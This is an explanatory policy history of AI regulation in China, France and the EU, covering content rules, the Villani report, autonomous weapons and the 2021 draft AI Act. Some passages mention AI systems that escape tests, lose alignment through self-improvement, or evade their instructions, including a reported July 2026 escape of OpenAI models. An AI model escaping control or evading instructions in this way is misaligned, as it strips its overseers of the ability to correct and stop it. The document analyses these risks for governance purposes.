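A provider must verify its users' identities, review what they enter and what the system produces, and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get the consent of the person shown. Such tools need a security assessment, as do tools whose output might affect national security or "the nation's image". The named harms include disinformation, fraud and violations of personal rights. These harms come mainly from people who choose to make fake content, and the rules require the provider to police them.

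The phrase "safe and controllable" appears once, in an article requiring providers to have "safe and controllable technical safeguard measures". The same article covers user registration, fraud prevention and the review of published information. A provider could satisfy the article with good filters and records, without learning whether its model pursues the goals it was given.

### Generative AI, 2023

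OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules. Those rules already covered machine-written text, but the regulator thought them inadequate and published a new draft in April 2023. The draft would have required providers to ensure that both training data and output were "true and accurate", which Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. That July, seven agencies, including the science ministry, issued a milder version that required providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

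The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 9 makes a provider legally responsible as a producer of online content, so if a chatbot writes a forbidden sentence, the company is treated as though it had published the sentence itself. The company must then stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities.

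Article 4 begins with core socialist values and prohibits content that incites subversion, separatism or terrorism. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, unfair competition and personal rights. The scholars Zou and Zhang concluded that the measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. As under the 2022 rules, providers whose services can influence public opinion need a security assessment and a registry filing. Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance of the filing until they were satisfied with the model, which in practice made it more like a licence.

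Article 2 of the measures exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption makes sense if the danger comes from what people read, but much less if it comes from what a model does. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, its developer would have no duty under these measures to report the escape.

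### Did the rules come from the plan?

The rules arguably carried out the 2017 plan. The State Council had asked for initial regulations by 2020 and for laws and security assessments by 2025, and the rules arrived roughly on that schedule. According to a commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the CAC and eight other departments, including the science ministry, set a goal in September 2021 of building a governance system for algorithm security within about three years. That would have met the 2025 deadline. The registry also resembles the plan's two-tier supervision, since companies assess an algorithm's design and officials supervise its use. The rules also address the plan's concerns about privacy, jobs and social stability.

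The case for older content controls rests on a more detailed history that begins before the plan. Sheehan reconstructed most of it. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his popular news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. Within days the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. The newspaper attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

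Toutiao's algorithm was under control in the technical sense, because it gave readers what they wanted, as its makers intended. The party objected that it could no longer hold an editor responsible for choosing a story. The 2021 norm on human responsibility is also meant to make a person answerable for a machine's choices, but the CAC came to this idea through its experience with newspapers and websites.

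Concern about synthetic media also started with online content. In February 2019 a user called Face Change Bro replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. A face-swapping app, Zao, caused a second outcry that August. By the end of the year the CAC had banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news, required labels on synthetic video, and told platforms to promote "positive" information through their recommendation systems. The 2022 and 2023 rules expanded on these requirements. Their filing threshold, a service's capacity to influence opinion or mobilise people, came from the CAC's 2018 guidance on internet services.

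All three sets of rules cite laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information as their basis, and do not cite the 2017 plan. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the recommendation rules. The State Council had wanted early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, but the CAC first regulated news feeds and face swaps.

Older content controls therefore explain more about these rules than the plan does, including which technologies they cover, which agency wrote them and why they focus on what the public sees. The plan probably helped by making AI regulation a national goal, which would have made it easier for the CAC to win other ministries' support. But the campaign against Toutiao was under way before the State Council published the plan, and it would likely have led to some version of the first rules anyway.

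Neither explanation accounts for every provision. A magazine investigation in September 2020 led to the protections for workers. It described delivery riders running red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms, and advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the resulting public anger was the reason for the provision. One expert also recommended modeling the registry on New York City's directory of algorithms used by its agencies, although the Chinese registry covers companies' algorithms, not the state's.

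The economy affected how strict the rules were. Carnegie Endowment (2025) divided Chinese AI policy into a period of minimal regulation from 2017 to early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, and then a looser period in which leaders wanted growth and feared falling behind. The recommendation and deep synthesis rules date from the crackdown. The CAC softened its draft rules for generative AI in the looser period, when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

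## 2018: the Villani report in France

In September 2017 the French prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani to recommend an AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani was a member of parliament and a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal. He worked on it for six months with a small full-time team that included a computer scientist, staff of the French Digital Council and an engineer from the defence procurement agency. Hundreds of experts and thousands of members of the public contributed ideas, and two science fiction writers supplied short stories.

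The team's report came out on 29 March 2018, the same day President Emmanuel Macron launched a national AI strategy. He promised €1.5 billion for AI during his five-year term, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In a speech covered by Digital Watch's *French president launches national AI strategy*, he said that the AI revolution "won't happen in 50 or 60 years, it's happening right now". Villani's team also focused on present dangers.

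### Everyday algorithms before existential threats

In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) wrote that recent progress had fed fears based on "the myth of Singularity". The Singularity is a hypothetical moment when machines begin to improve themselves so fast that people can no longer understand or control them. The team complained that some of the most prominent figures in AI promoted such ideas, and that Silicon Valley still dominated European thinking about the technology. In the ethics chapter, they briefly set aside AI's "existential threats" as "purely speculative considerations" and then discussed the "everyday" algorithms that arrange people's news, help them decide what to buy and plan their exercise.

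Unlike the White House in 2016, Villani's team gave no reasons for setting superintelligence aside, perhaps because few people in the French debate were asking for them. *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, by a group of Toulouse mathematicians (Besse, Garivier and colleagues, 2018), listed the fears that AI had provoked: invasion of privacy, opaque decisions, lost jobs and lost sovereignty.

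### Opaque systems and copied prejudice

In older software, a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program refuses every loan application below a certain income, anyone can check whether that rule caused a refusal. Nobody can write good enough rules for telling cats from dogs in photographs, so engineers train a neural network instead. Training adjusts what may be millions of numbers in the network until it sorts the pictures well. The engineers can read all of those numbers and still not know why the network gave a particular answer.

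Villani's team thought being unable to explain a result mattered little for one photograph but a great deal for a loan. The report called it "inconceivable to accept what cannot be justified" in decisions about credit, jobs, housing, justice or health. The House of Lords took a similar position a few weeks later. The French team admitted that models that are easier to explain usually performed worse. It hoped that research would reduce this conflict, but did not say what hospitals should do in the meantime.

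The team also gave examples of prejudice in software. Google's advertising system was more likely to offer women lower-paid jobs, and crime-prediction programs recommended more surveillance of poor Black neighbourhoods in the United States. The team concluded that such algorithms "only reproduce the prejudice that already exists in the data". This is too simple, because accurate data can also produce an unfair model, as the White House's example of the false-name detector had shown. The team's proposals for testing were better than its diagnosis, since testing a model's results would reveal unfairness that cleaning the data would not fix.

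Its longest example was COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending that the White House had also discussed. ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly rated Black prisoners as high risks about twice as often as white ones, and often rated white prisoners who did reoffend as low risks. The tool's maker disputed ProPublica's analysis. Villani's team feared that courts were keeping some people in prison needlessly and releasing others who were more dangerous.

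### The judge who agrees with the machine

Police forces, first in the United States and then in Europe, were trying two kinds of predictive policing. One maps where crimes are likely so that patrols can go there, and the other tries to identify people who may commit crimes or become victims. French forces were still considering whether to use them.

The Villani report raised concerns about how predictive software would change the way its users make decisions. A judge can simply follow a score that rates a prisoner as dangerous, but to release the prisoner, the judge has to study the file and defend the decision if it turns out badly. A police officer likewise finds it easier to follow a computer's patrol route than to object to it. The report conceded that software has one advantage over judges, who under strain sometimes free fewer prisoners at the end of the day than in the morning.

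Since 1978, French law had prohibited courts from basing a decision solely on automated profiling and had given people the right to challenge the logic behind it. But a judge who approves every recommendation is still formally making the decision, so the prohibition does little about the pressure to agree. The team wanted a procedure fixed in advance that would always make a human responsible, whether the person who made the decision, the person who created the algorithm, or several people jointly. The team insisted that organisations remain liable for any damage but left the terms of that liability for later.

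In these examples the danger comes from institutional failure, in which an organisation relies too much on software that mostly does what its makers built it to do.

### Auditors, invented applicants and collective rights

The Villani report proposed that the state appoint a body of certified experts who could inspect an algorithm's documents and data and test the algorithm by any means necessary. Courts, independent regulators and the Defender of Rights, an official who handles discrimination complaints, could call on them. Certification mattered because courts often do not accept outside observations of an algorithm's behaviour as evidence.

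The auditors would not always need the source code, which companies guard as a trade secret and which may reveal little. They could test a recruitment website, for example, by submitting a very large number of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers, then comparing who gets an interview and what salaries the site proposes. The invented applicants would have to be representative of the site's real users. The team suggested that the state could force companies to open an interface for such tests. It also wanted support for journalists and associations doing similar work, since it doubted that any French group could match ProPublica's five full-time specialists.

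The Villani report also proposed that developers carry out a *discrimination impact assessment*, modelled on the privacy assessment in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under the GDPR, a company assesses its own risks, corrects them and shows its work to inspectors if they ask. This leaves companies freer than a system of prior approval would. But a company assessing itself has a reason to find no discrimination, so the assessment would work best if auditors checked it.

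Privacy law protects data about identifiable individuals, but a program that decides how many police patrols or Amazon couriers to send to each neighbourhood can disadvantage everyone who lives in one without using data about any particular resident. The team therefore also proposed collective rights over data. It was vague about these rights, except that victims should be able to win compensation in class actions over personal data. At the time, such actions could only stop a violation.

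The report also proposed remedies meant to change how people build and discuss AI. All engineering and computer science students would study ethics, and a national committee on digital ethics would advise the government and organise public debate. Researchers would receive money to develop models that are easier to understand, design clearer interfaces and study what makes an explanation satisfactory. These three topics came from a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency.

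### Dependence on foreign platforms

Villani's team wrote that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects, borrowing the term from a 2013 parliamentary report. American platforms received almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France. The education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft, and the domestic intelligence service used software from Palantir, an American company with links to the CIA.

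This danger doesn't fit the three sources well, because French ministries can become dependent on Microsoft even if Microsoft is careful and wishes France no harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call the danger structural, because it would remain even if any one executive had acted differently. The worry resembles the Chinese State Council's concern about foreign technology and the political sense of "controllable".

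The team proposed mostly industrial remedies. It wanted companies to pool data and public bodies to favour European suppliers when competition was clearly unbalanced. It also valued the GDPR partly as protection for European industry, arguing that Facebook, Amazon and Google would have found it harder to enter the market if the law had existed 20 years earlier.

The government's policy was less consistent. It tried to build on foreign companies' interest in Paris, where, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, Google and Facebook had announced larger investments in their AI laboratories earlier that year. It also placed the Health Data Hub, a new platform for medical research, on a large American company's cloud. According to the Cour des comptes report *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), France's highest administrative court found in October 2020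 that it could not entirely rule out requests for the data from American intelligence services. The report adds that ministers promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but missed the deadline.

The Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, found that the platform had operated slowly as a result. It criticised the debate for focusing on where to store the data without comparing the actual risks with the benefits to patients and the economy. Fear of dependence can therefore do harm too, especially when there is no good domestic alternative.

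### France's position on autonomous weapons

France opened the international discussion of lethal autonomous weapons in 2013, under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Villani report said that the difficulty of distinguishing autonomous weapons from others had complicated the talks. It proposed a scale like the one for self-driving cars, which runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the car handles any situation as a person would. Torpedoes, remotely operated systems and anti-missile defences would not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The report said that the public mainly feared a weapon at the equivalent of level 5, which did not yet exist.

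Villani's team warned that a broad definition could threaten weapons France already had, while a narrow one might cover nothing relevant. The team wanted France to lead the work on rules "without having to forego advanced capabilities" or fall behind other states. It also worried about proliferation, because civilian companies now developed the necessary components and anyone with a grounding in AI could turn them into weapons. In that case the danger comes from human intent, and the team proposed an observatory to monitor the threat.

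The armed forces ministry set up a permanent Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020 and asked it about autonomous weapons. In the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021), the members distinguished two kinds of weapon:

- A *fully autonomous* weapon can change its own rules of operation, and so may depart from the limits that commanders set. It can act without a commander assessing the situation.
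- A *partially autonomous* weapon can identify, intercept and attack targets, but only on a commander's orders and within limits of time and space that it cannot change.

The committee supported the government's existing decision to renounce fully autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons would break the chain of command and could not be relied on to obey the laws of war. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under strict conditions. For example, only the chain of command could change the targets of a mission in progress, and a weapon would need approval to assign another weapon a mission outside the original limits. The committee also wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against enemies' fully autonomous weapons.

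France gave up little under this definition, because a missile that chose its own target within an assigned area could presumably still count as partially autonomous. The British definition had a similar weakness, but the French committee did more to compensate for it by proposing controls on the weapons it would permit. Those controls mostly treat the danger as institutional failure, because they make commanders and designers responsible for what a weapon does.

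### What the money bought

The first phase of the strategy ran from 2018 to 2022. The Cour des comptes estimated that the government planned to spend €1.53 billion and committed about €1.27 billion, though officials had great difficulty reconstructing the figures. Research received €588 million, more than planned, and defence and security received €366 million. Support for the wider economy received €114 million of a planned €390 million. The government committed none of the €128 million it had intended for higher education outside doctoral programmes.

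Much of the research money went to centres of the kind Villani had proposed. In April 2019 an international jury chose four interdisciplinary AI institutes, in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse, with 150 research chairs between them. They did not really start work until 2021. The armed forces received the next largest share, which is unsurprising since Villani's team had made defence and security one of its four priority sectors. The French research institute IRIS observed in *Villani's Report* (2018) that the team's military recommendations closely followed American and Chinese strategies, including their efforts to combine civilian and military research.

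Spending on safety was a smaller part of the plan. One programme studied how to secure and certify critical AI systems, such as those in industry. It funded work on technical standards and Confiance.ai, which published more than a hundred software components for trustworthy AI. France and Canada also used their G7 presidencies to start the Global Partnership on AI, which had no power to impose rules. Its experts advise governments on trustworthy AI, work and data.

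### The remedies France left out

About a third of the Villani team's recommendations were still largely waiting in 2025, according to the Cour des comptes. The ethics committee was among the earlier successes. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that Philippe requested work on digital ethics in July 2019, and the resulting pilot committee published an opinion on autonomous vehicles in May 2021. Most of the proposals that would have restricted companies had less success:

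| Proposal | What France had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Certified auditors with access to companies' systems | Apparently no such body, though a government unit called PEReN analysed online platforms for regulators |
| Discrimination impact assessment | No general requirement in French law |
| Collective data rights | No general right, but a law of June 2018 allowed compensation in class actions over personal data |
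| Ethics teaching for engineers | Not a priority in the strategy's first phase |
| Observatory for autonomous weapons | Apparently never created |

France adopted proposals for research or advice faster than proposals to give outsiders the power to inspect companies. It had some reason to wait for European rules on inspection, since a company can sell the same software across the whole single market, and the EU's AI Act later addressed part of this issue. But France could train its engineers in ethics and appoint expert witnesses for its own courts without EU rules.

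### Was it right to set existential threats aside?

Villani's team had good reasons to focus on everyday algorithms. AI systems in 2018 performed narrow tasks, and none could plausibly have escaped human control, so a law against escape would have had nothing to regulate, but American courts were already using COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. The White House had argued that work on present problems prepares governments for worse ones, and that applied to auditing too. Because Silicon Valley had so much influence over the debate, studying harms to French citizens was also a way for France to set its own priorities.

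But the team speculated about other subjects, warning that the world's data storage needs could exceed the available silicon by 2040, and it wanted the ethics committee to take a long view. Being speculative was therefore not a good enough reason to exclude existential threats. The idea was not false just because prominent people in Silicon Valley promoted it. Research would also have been cheap compared with €1.5 billion, and the American research plan of 2016 already listed useful topics, such as how to confine a system during testing. Auditing recruitment software with invented CVs is not a substitute for that work, because the auditors look for a harm they have already thought of and assume that the software treats their applicants like real ones.

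The team was probably right to leave loss of control out of its proposals for new laws, but it should have included the subject in its research programme. It should also have asked someone to watch for signs that AI was advancing faster than expected, as the White House had recommended. When the government announced the second phase of its strategy in November 2021, it did not anticipate the importance of generative AI. After ChatGPT appeared a year later, the government had to move money from other projects to catch up.

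## 2018 to 2021: the European Union moves from ethics guidelines to a draft law

The European rules that France was waiting for reached a first full draft in April 2021. Four years earlier, EU politicians had started out worrying that machines might act on their own and that nobody would be responsible for the damage. By 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, was mainly worried about companies and public bodies using AI carelessly, and it designed the law to address that danger.

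### Robots that nobody could answer for

The European Parliament votes on EU laws but cannot formally propose them, so in February 2017 it asked the Commission for a law on robots. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of the request, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). She warned that within a few decades AI could surpass human intellect in a way that threatened humanity's control over its creation, and perhaps its ability "to ensure the survival of the species". In the adopted resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (European Parliament, 2017), members kept the possibility of superhuman AI "in the long-term" but deleted the warning about control and survival. They still wanted people to have control over intelligent machines at all times. They also called for research into long-term risks and attached a model licence under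 which designers should build in kill switches.

Most of the argument was about liability. Under a 1985 EU directive, someone hurt by a product had to prove the damage, a defect and a causal link between them. If a care robot leaves the factory in good order, learns from months in one household and then knocks a patient over, the patient may be unable to find a defect, and the manufacturer may have been unable to foresee the movement. The Parliament saw the autonomous system as the source of danger, and concluded that existing law would not cover robots that learn from their own experience in "a unique and unforeseeable manner".

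Members suggested mostly financial remedies, including compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for victims not covered by insurance. They said a trainer's responsibility should increase with the length of the robot's training. They also asked the Commission to study six legal options, the most famous of which was to eventually make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

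A company is already a legal person in a similar sense, since it can own money and lose it in court. A robot earns nothing, so its makers and owners would presumably have to supply the money. The patient could then claim without first working out which of them was at fault. But another of the six options would have limited the liability of manufacturers who paid into a fund, and a manufacturer that can cap its losses has less reason to build a safe robot. Members conceded that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

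In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. Andrea Renda (2019), writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, complained that "noise and fear" had tainted the European debate, and noted that the Parliament's resolution mentioned Frankenstein on its first page. Most of the resolution, however, deals with insurance, drones, surgeons' training and technical standards.

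### The Commission's reply

The European Commission set out its own strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April 2018. It acknowledged the Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" in half a sentence and did not take up the idea of electronic persons. The Parliament had argued that the more autonomous robots become, the less anyone can treat them as simple tools. The Commission returned to treating AI as a tool that people could use for good or malicious ends, "like every technology".

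Officials accepted that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had foreseen when they were first switched on, so they decided to check whether existing safety and liability rules still worked. They promised guidance on the 1985 directive and a report on any gaps by mid-2019. In November 2019, an expert group on liability concluded that machines did not need legal personality, because existing people and organisations could answer for the harm. The Parliament gave up the idea of legal personality for machines in October 2020.

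The rest of the strategy was about investment and trust. The Commission estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion in Europe, against at least €12.1 billion in North America. It promised €1.5 billion of EU research money by the end of 2020, and wanted public and private investment together to exceed €20 billion a year over the next decade. It expected Europeans to adopt AI faster if they trusted it, so it wanted ethics guidelines by the end of 2018.

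### From red lines to "critical concerns"

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write the ethics guidelines. According to slides that Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, showed at the European Parliament, 23 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, and only four were philosophers.

The group asked Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the two held several workshops and settled on a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. A leaked early draft listed "Red Lines", uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory",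 according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*.

The public never had a chance to comment on that list. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published for consultation on 18 December, replaced the red lines with "critical concerns", and the members said they had not agreed how serious these were. In a passage on citizens' rights, the group still wrote that governments should never subject people to systematic scoring. But five pages later it discussed how to make scoring acceptable, through transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out.

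The last critical concern was about the distant future, and the group called it "highly controversial" among its own members. They thought such scenarios might be very unlikely but very harmful, and wanted money spent on reducing the uncertainty. In a footnote they described an AGI that builds a more powerful successor, which builds another in turn. Even if the designers had carefully given the first system human values, nothing would guarantee that later systems kept them, so the AI "might lose alignment with human values". A system could therefore become dangerous even if everyone involved was competent and well-meaning. Few official texts of the time described autonomous systems as a source of danger so precisely.

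The group received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented its final text on 8 April 2019. The final text left out the mechanism that explained why people were worried. It kept only a short paragraph recommending regular assessments of "hypothetical" long-term concerns, and a footnote noting that some people counted AGI among these while many others thought it unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly exaggerated when they wrote that the section had disappeared completely.

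The guidelines did not use the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable" either. The group asked developers to weigh conflicts between principles and document the result. It added that if no ethically acceptable trade-off existed, nobody should go ahead with the system in that form. This could work as a red line, but each developer would decide for itself where the line was.

### Metzinger's complaint

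Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best text on the subject in the world. He described them as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He thought their central idea, trustworthy AI, was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, and that reliable AI would only help a dishonest company be dishonest more effectively. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, was also disappointed, as he wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

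Metzinger used "ethics washing" to mean that companies encourage debates about ethics to delay or replace regulation. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), he warned that technology firms were also paying for academic research to create an illusion of action.

His account of the red lines has some support. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for large technology companies, had made sure the term was removed. The lobbyist declined to comment. But industry does not seem to have been responsible for removing the long-term section. Klöver and Fanta reported that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if those concerns stayed in. Floridi had argued in a 2016 essay that truly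 intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Someone with that view will reasonably think a page about self-improving AGI distracts from the problems of existing systems, such as those already used to refuse people loans.

Floridi (2019), in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, defended the final text as a clear benchmark for judging whether people develop AI responsibly. He disclosed that Google Europe, which also had a seat in the group, had funded some of his research. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group, offered a more modest defence in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She described the group's work as part of a continuing journey towards proper governance of AI, a view that required the guidelines only to be a good start.

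Later events mostly support Smuha's view on whether regulation would follow. Two years later the Commission proposed a binding law, which restored several of the red lines dropped from the guidelines. Metzinger was right that the guidelines were short-sighted, because the proposed law did not restore the long-term concerns.

### The White Paper of February 2020

Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the Commission in December 2019, had promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The Commission instead published a consultation document, the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence, on 19 February 2020. It divided the possible harm into material harm, such as injury, death or damage to property, and immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy or discrimination in access to a job. It then looked at where existing law fell short.

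The Commission worried that a biased AI system could violate the fundamental rights of far more people than one prejudiced manager could, because it can apply the same bias to a whole population. The system's opacity would also make the bias hard to prove. On safety, the White Paper gave the example of a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road. EU safety law covered products but generally not services, and it was unclear how far it covered software sold on its own. The law also focused on products as they were when sold, although an update or further learning can change them afterwards.

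The Parliament had raised the liability problem in 2017. A person hit by a self-driving car would struggle to prove a defect in software that few people understand, and several companies might have supplied parts of it. The Commission still treated the machine as a product, and wanted to make sure that the victim could get compensation.

The White Paper proposed strict rules only for "high-risk" AI. A system would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as health care or transport, and for a risky purpose. The rules would therefore not cover a hospital's appointment software. As an exception, AI used in recruitment would always count as high-risk.

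Metzinger and another member of the expert group, Mark Coeckelbergh, assessed the plan two months later in a Tagesspiegel Background article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. They thought its strongest proposal was to check systems before anyone could sell them in Europe. They disliked the division into sectors, because an application that works in one sector soon spreads to others, and anything not clearly marked as high-risk could enter Europe unchecked. They also complained that the Commission had not consulted the expert group on the paper or even sent it a copy.

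### The draft law

The Commission proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 April 2021. It replaced the test based on sectors with one based on *intended purpose*, which the draft defined as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The purpose placed most systems in one of four tiers:

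| Tier | What put a system there | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice on a short list | A public authority scores people's trustworthiness and penalises them in unrelated matters | Ban |
| High risk | A safety role in a product that already needs an outside check, or a purpose listed in one of eight areas | Software that marks university entrance exams | Checks before sale and duties afterwards |
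| Limited risk | Conversing with people, reading their emotions or producing deepfakes | A customer service chatbot | Tell people what they are dealing with |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | A spam filter | Voluntary codes of conduct |

The draft law adopted only some of Metzinger's red lines. It would ban social scoring by public authorities. It would also ban police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks or pursue suspects in serious crimes. Systems that conceal what they are would have to disclose it. The draft did not cover autonomous weapons, because it excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes.

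Most of the text dealt with high-risk systems. The provider had to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them, use suitable data, write technical documentation, and make the system keep logs. It also had to design the system so that the people overseeing it could understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, overrule its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. The "user", the organisation that runs the system, had lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, watch for problems, and suspend the system and tell the provider if it seemed dangerous.

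Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks a product against the legal requirements. The EU already used this procedure for products such as toys and lifts. After the assessment, the manufacturer attaches the CE mark. For nearly all the purposes listed in the eight areas, the provider could do the assessment itself. The main exception was remote biometric identification, which needed an outside assessor unless the provider followed recognised technical standards.

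### A hiring tool under the draft

Suppose a small company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it.

1. **Purpose.** The brochure promises to "find your best candidates". The draft listed the screening of job applications, so the tool is high-risk.
2. **Data.** The developer trained the tool on the chain's past hiring decisions, and most of the managers hired were men. The draft required data to be representative, "free of errors and complete", a standard that no real set of records meets. More usefully, it let developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.
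3. **Documents and logs.** The developer writes down how the tool works, how accurate it is, and how it performs for the groups it will be used on. The tool records its own operation, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.
4. **Oversight.** A recruiter must be able to ignore the ranking. She has 400 applications and an afternoon, however, so she will probably read only the top 20. The draft mentioned this tendency to defer to machines, which the Villani report had also described, but a warning does not give her more time.
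5. **Assessment.** The developer checks its own work, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and enters the tool in a public EU database. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.
6. **After the sale.** The chain monitors the tool and keeps the logs. If the tool breaks laws that protect fundamental rights, the developer must report it to the authorities within 15 days of finding out. Bad data could cost the developer up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

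The draft gave an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranked 300th no role in this procedure, and no right to an explanation or to complain to a regulator. She would have to rely on privacy and discrimination law, and would first have to suspect that something had gone wrong. But the draft gave regulators more power than any earlier instrument in the West had. They could demand the documentation, test the tool and, if necessary, see its source code. On the reading test's last two questions, the draft's main source of danger is institutional failure, because it would prevent harm by making companies more careful and would give the power to market regulators.

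### What intended purpose could not reach

Regulating AI by its purpose was sensible for software built to do one job, which described nearly all commercial AI when the Commission began its work. As the expert group had pointed out, the same technique can recommend songs or cancer treatments, and only the medical use needs inspection. Regulators can also learn a product's purpose from its marketing material.

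By April 2021, the draft law's method of classifying systems by their intended purpose already didn't fit some important ones. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write stories, summarise contracts or answer customers depending on what someone typed. Such a model has either no intended purpose in the draft's sense or thousands of them. Its developer could describe it as a general tool for working with text and keep it out of the high-risk tier.

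Suppose the small company had built its hiring tool on a model like this. As the provider, it would have to vouch for the quality of training data it had never seen. Only the model's developer could examine that data, and the developer had no binding duty to help. In a recital, which explains a law without creating duties, the Commission wrote that suppliers of "pre-trained models" should cooperate "as appropriate". The draft therefore put most of the responsibility on the company, even though it knew less about the model than the developer did. The EU later added separate rules for general-purpose models.

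Danger from a model's own behaviour was even harder to fit into the draft law. The draft required providers of high-risk systems to consider use for the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defined as resulting from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A misaligned system, which pursues a goal nobody gave it, fits neither category, because its departure from the intended purpose comes from the system itself.

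The stop button would have helped in some cases, but the draft required one only for high-risk systems. Programming was not on the list of high-risk purposes, so the developer of an AI agent whose stated purpose was to write software would have had no duty to test whether the agent evades its instructions, even if a bank let it change live payment systems. The Commission could not easily have closed this gap later. The draft allowed it to add new purposes without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, all of which described what people use AI for.

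The expert group's argument over long-term concerns probably did not cause this gap. The deleted passage asked for research and attention, and the draft's structure came from decades of EU product law. But the footnote on self-improving AGI described a harm that begins when a system departs from its designers' intentions. If the group had kept the footnote, the Commission's lawyers would at least have had a reason to ask how a law based on those intentions would handle such a system.

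## 2021 to 2024: loss of control enters British and American documents

The European draft law of April 2021 had no good way to deal with a system that departs from its makers' intentions. The American and British governments also paid the danger little attention that year. An American commission wrote at length about AI and national security, focusing mostly on China, and Britain's national strategy had one sentence on AGI that does not share human aims. By the end of 2023, both governments had adopted policies that covered loss of control.

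### The American commission and rival states

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the commissioners, and that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission. His deputy was Robert Work, the defence official who had expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first. Executives from Amazon and Oracle, which sell computing services to the government, were also commissioners.

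In the NSCAI's *Final Report*, which came out in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade. They set out the dangers in more detail in a chapter called NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*. A footnote there defines a threat as an adversary's capability paired with a vulnerability. On that definition, an AI system that goes wrong by itself cannot be a threat, because there is no adversary. The commissioners listed five threats:

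| Threat | Main remedy |
|---|---|
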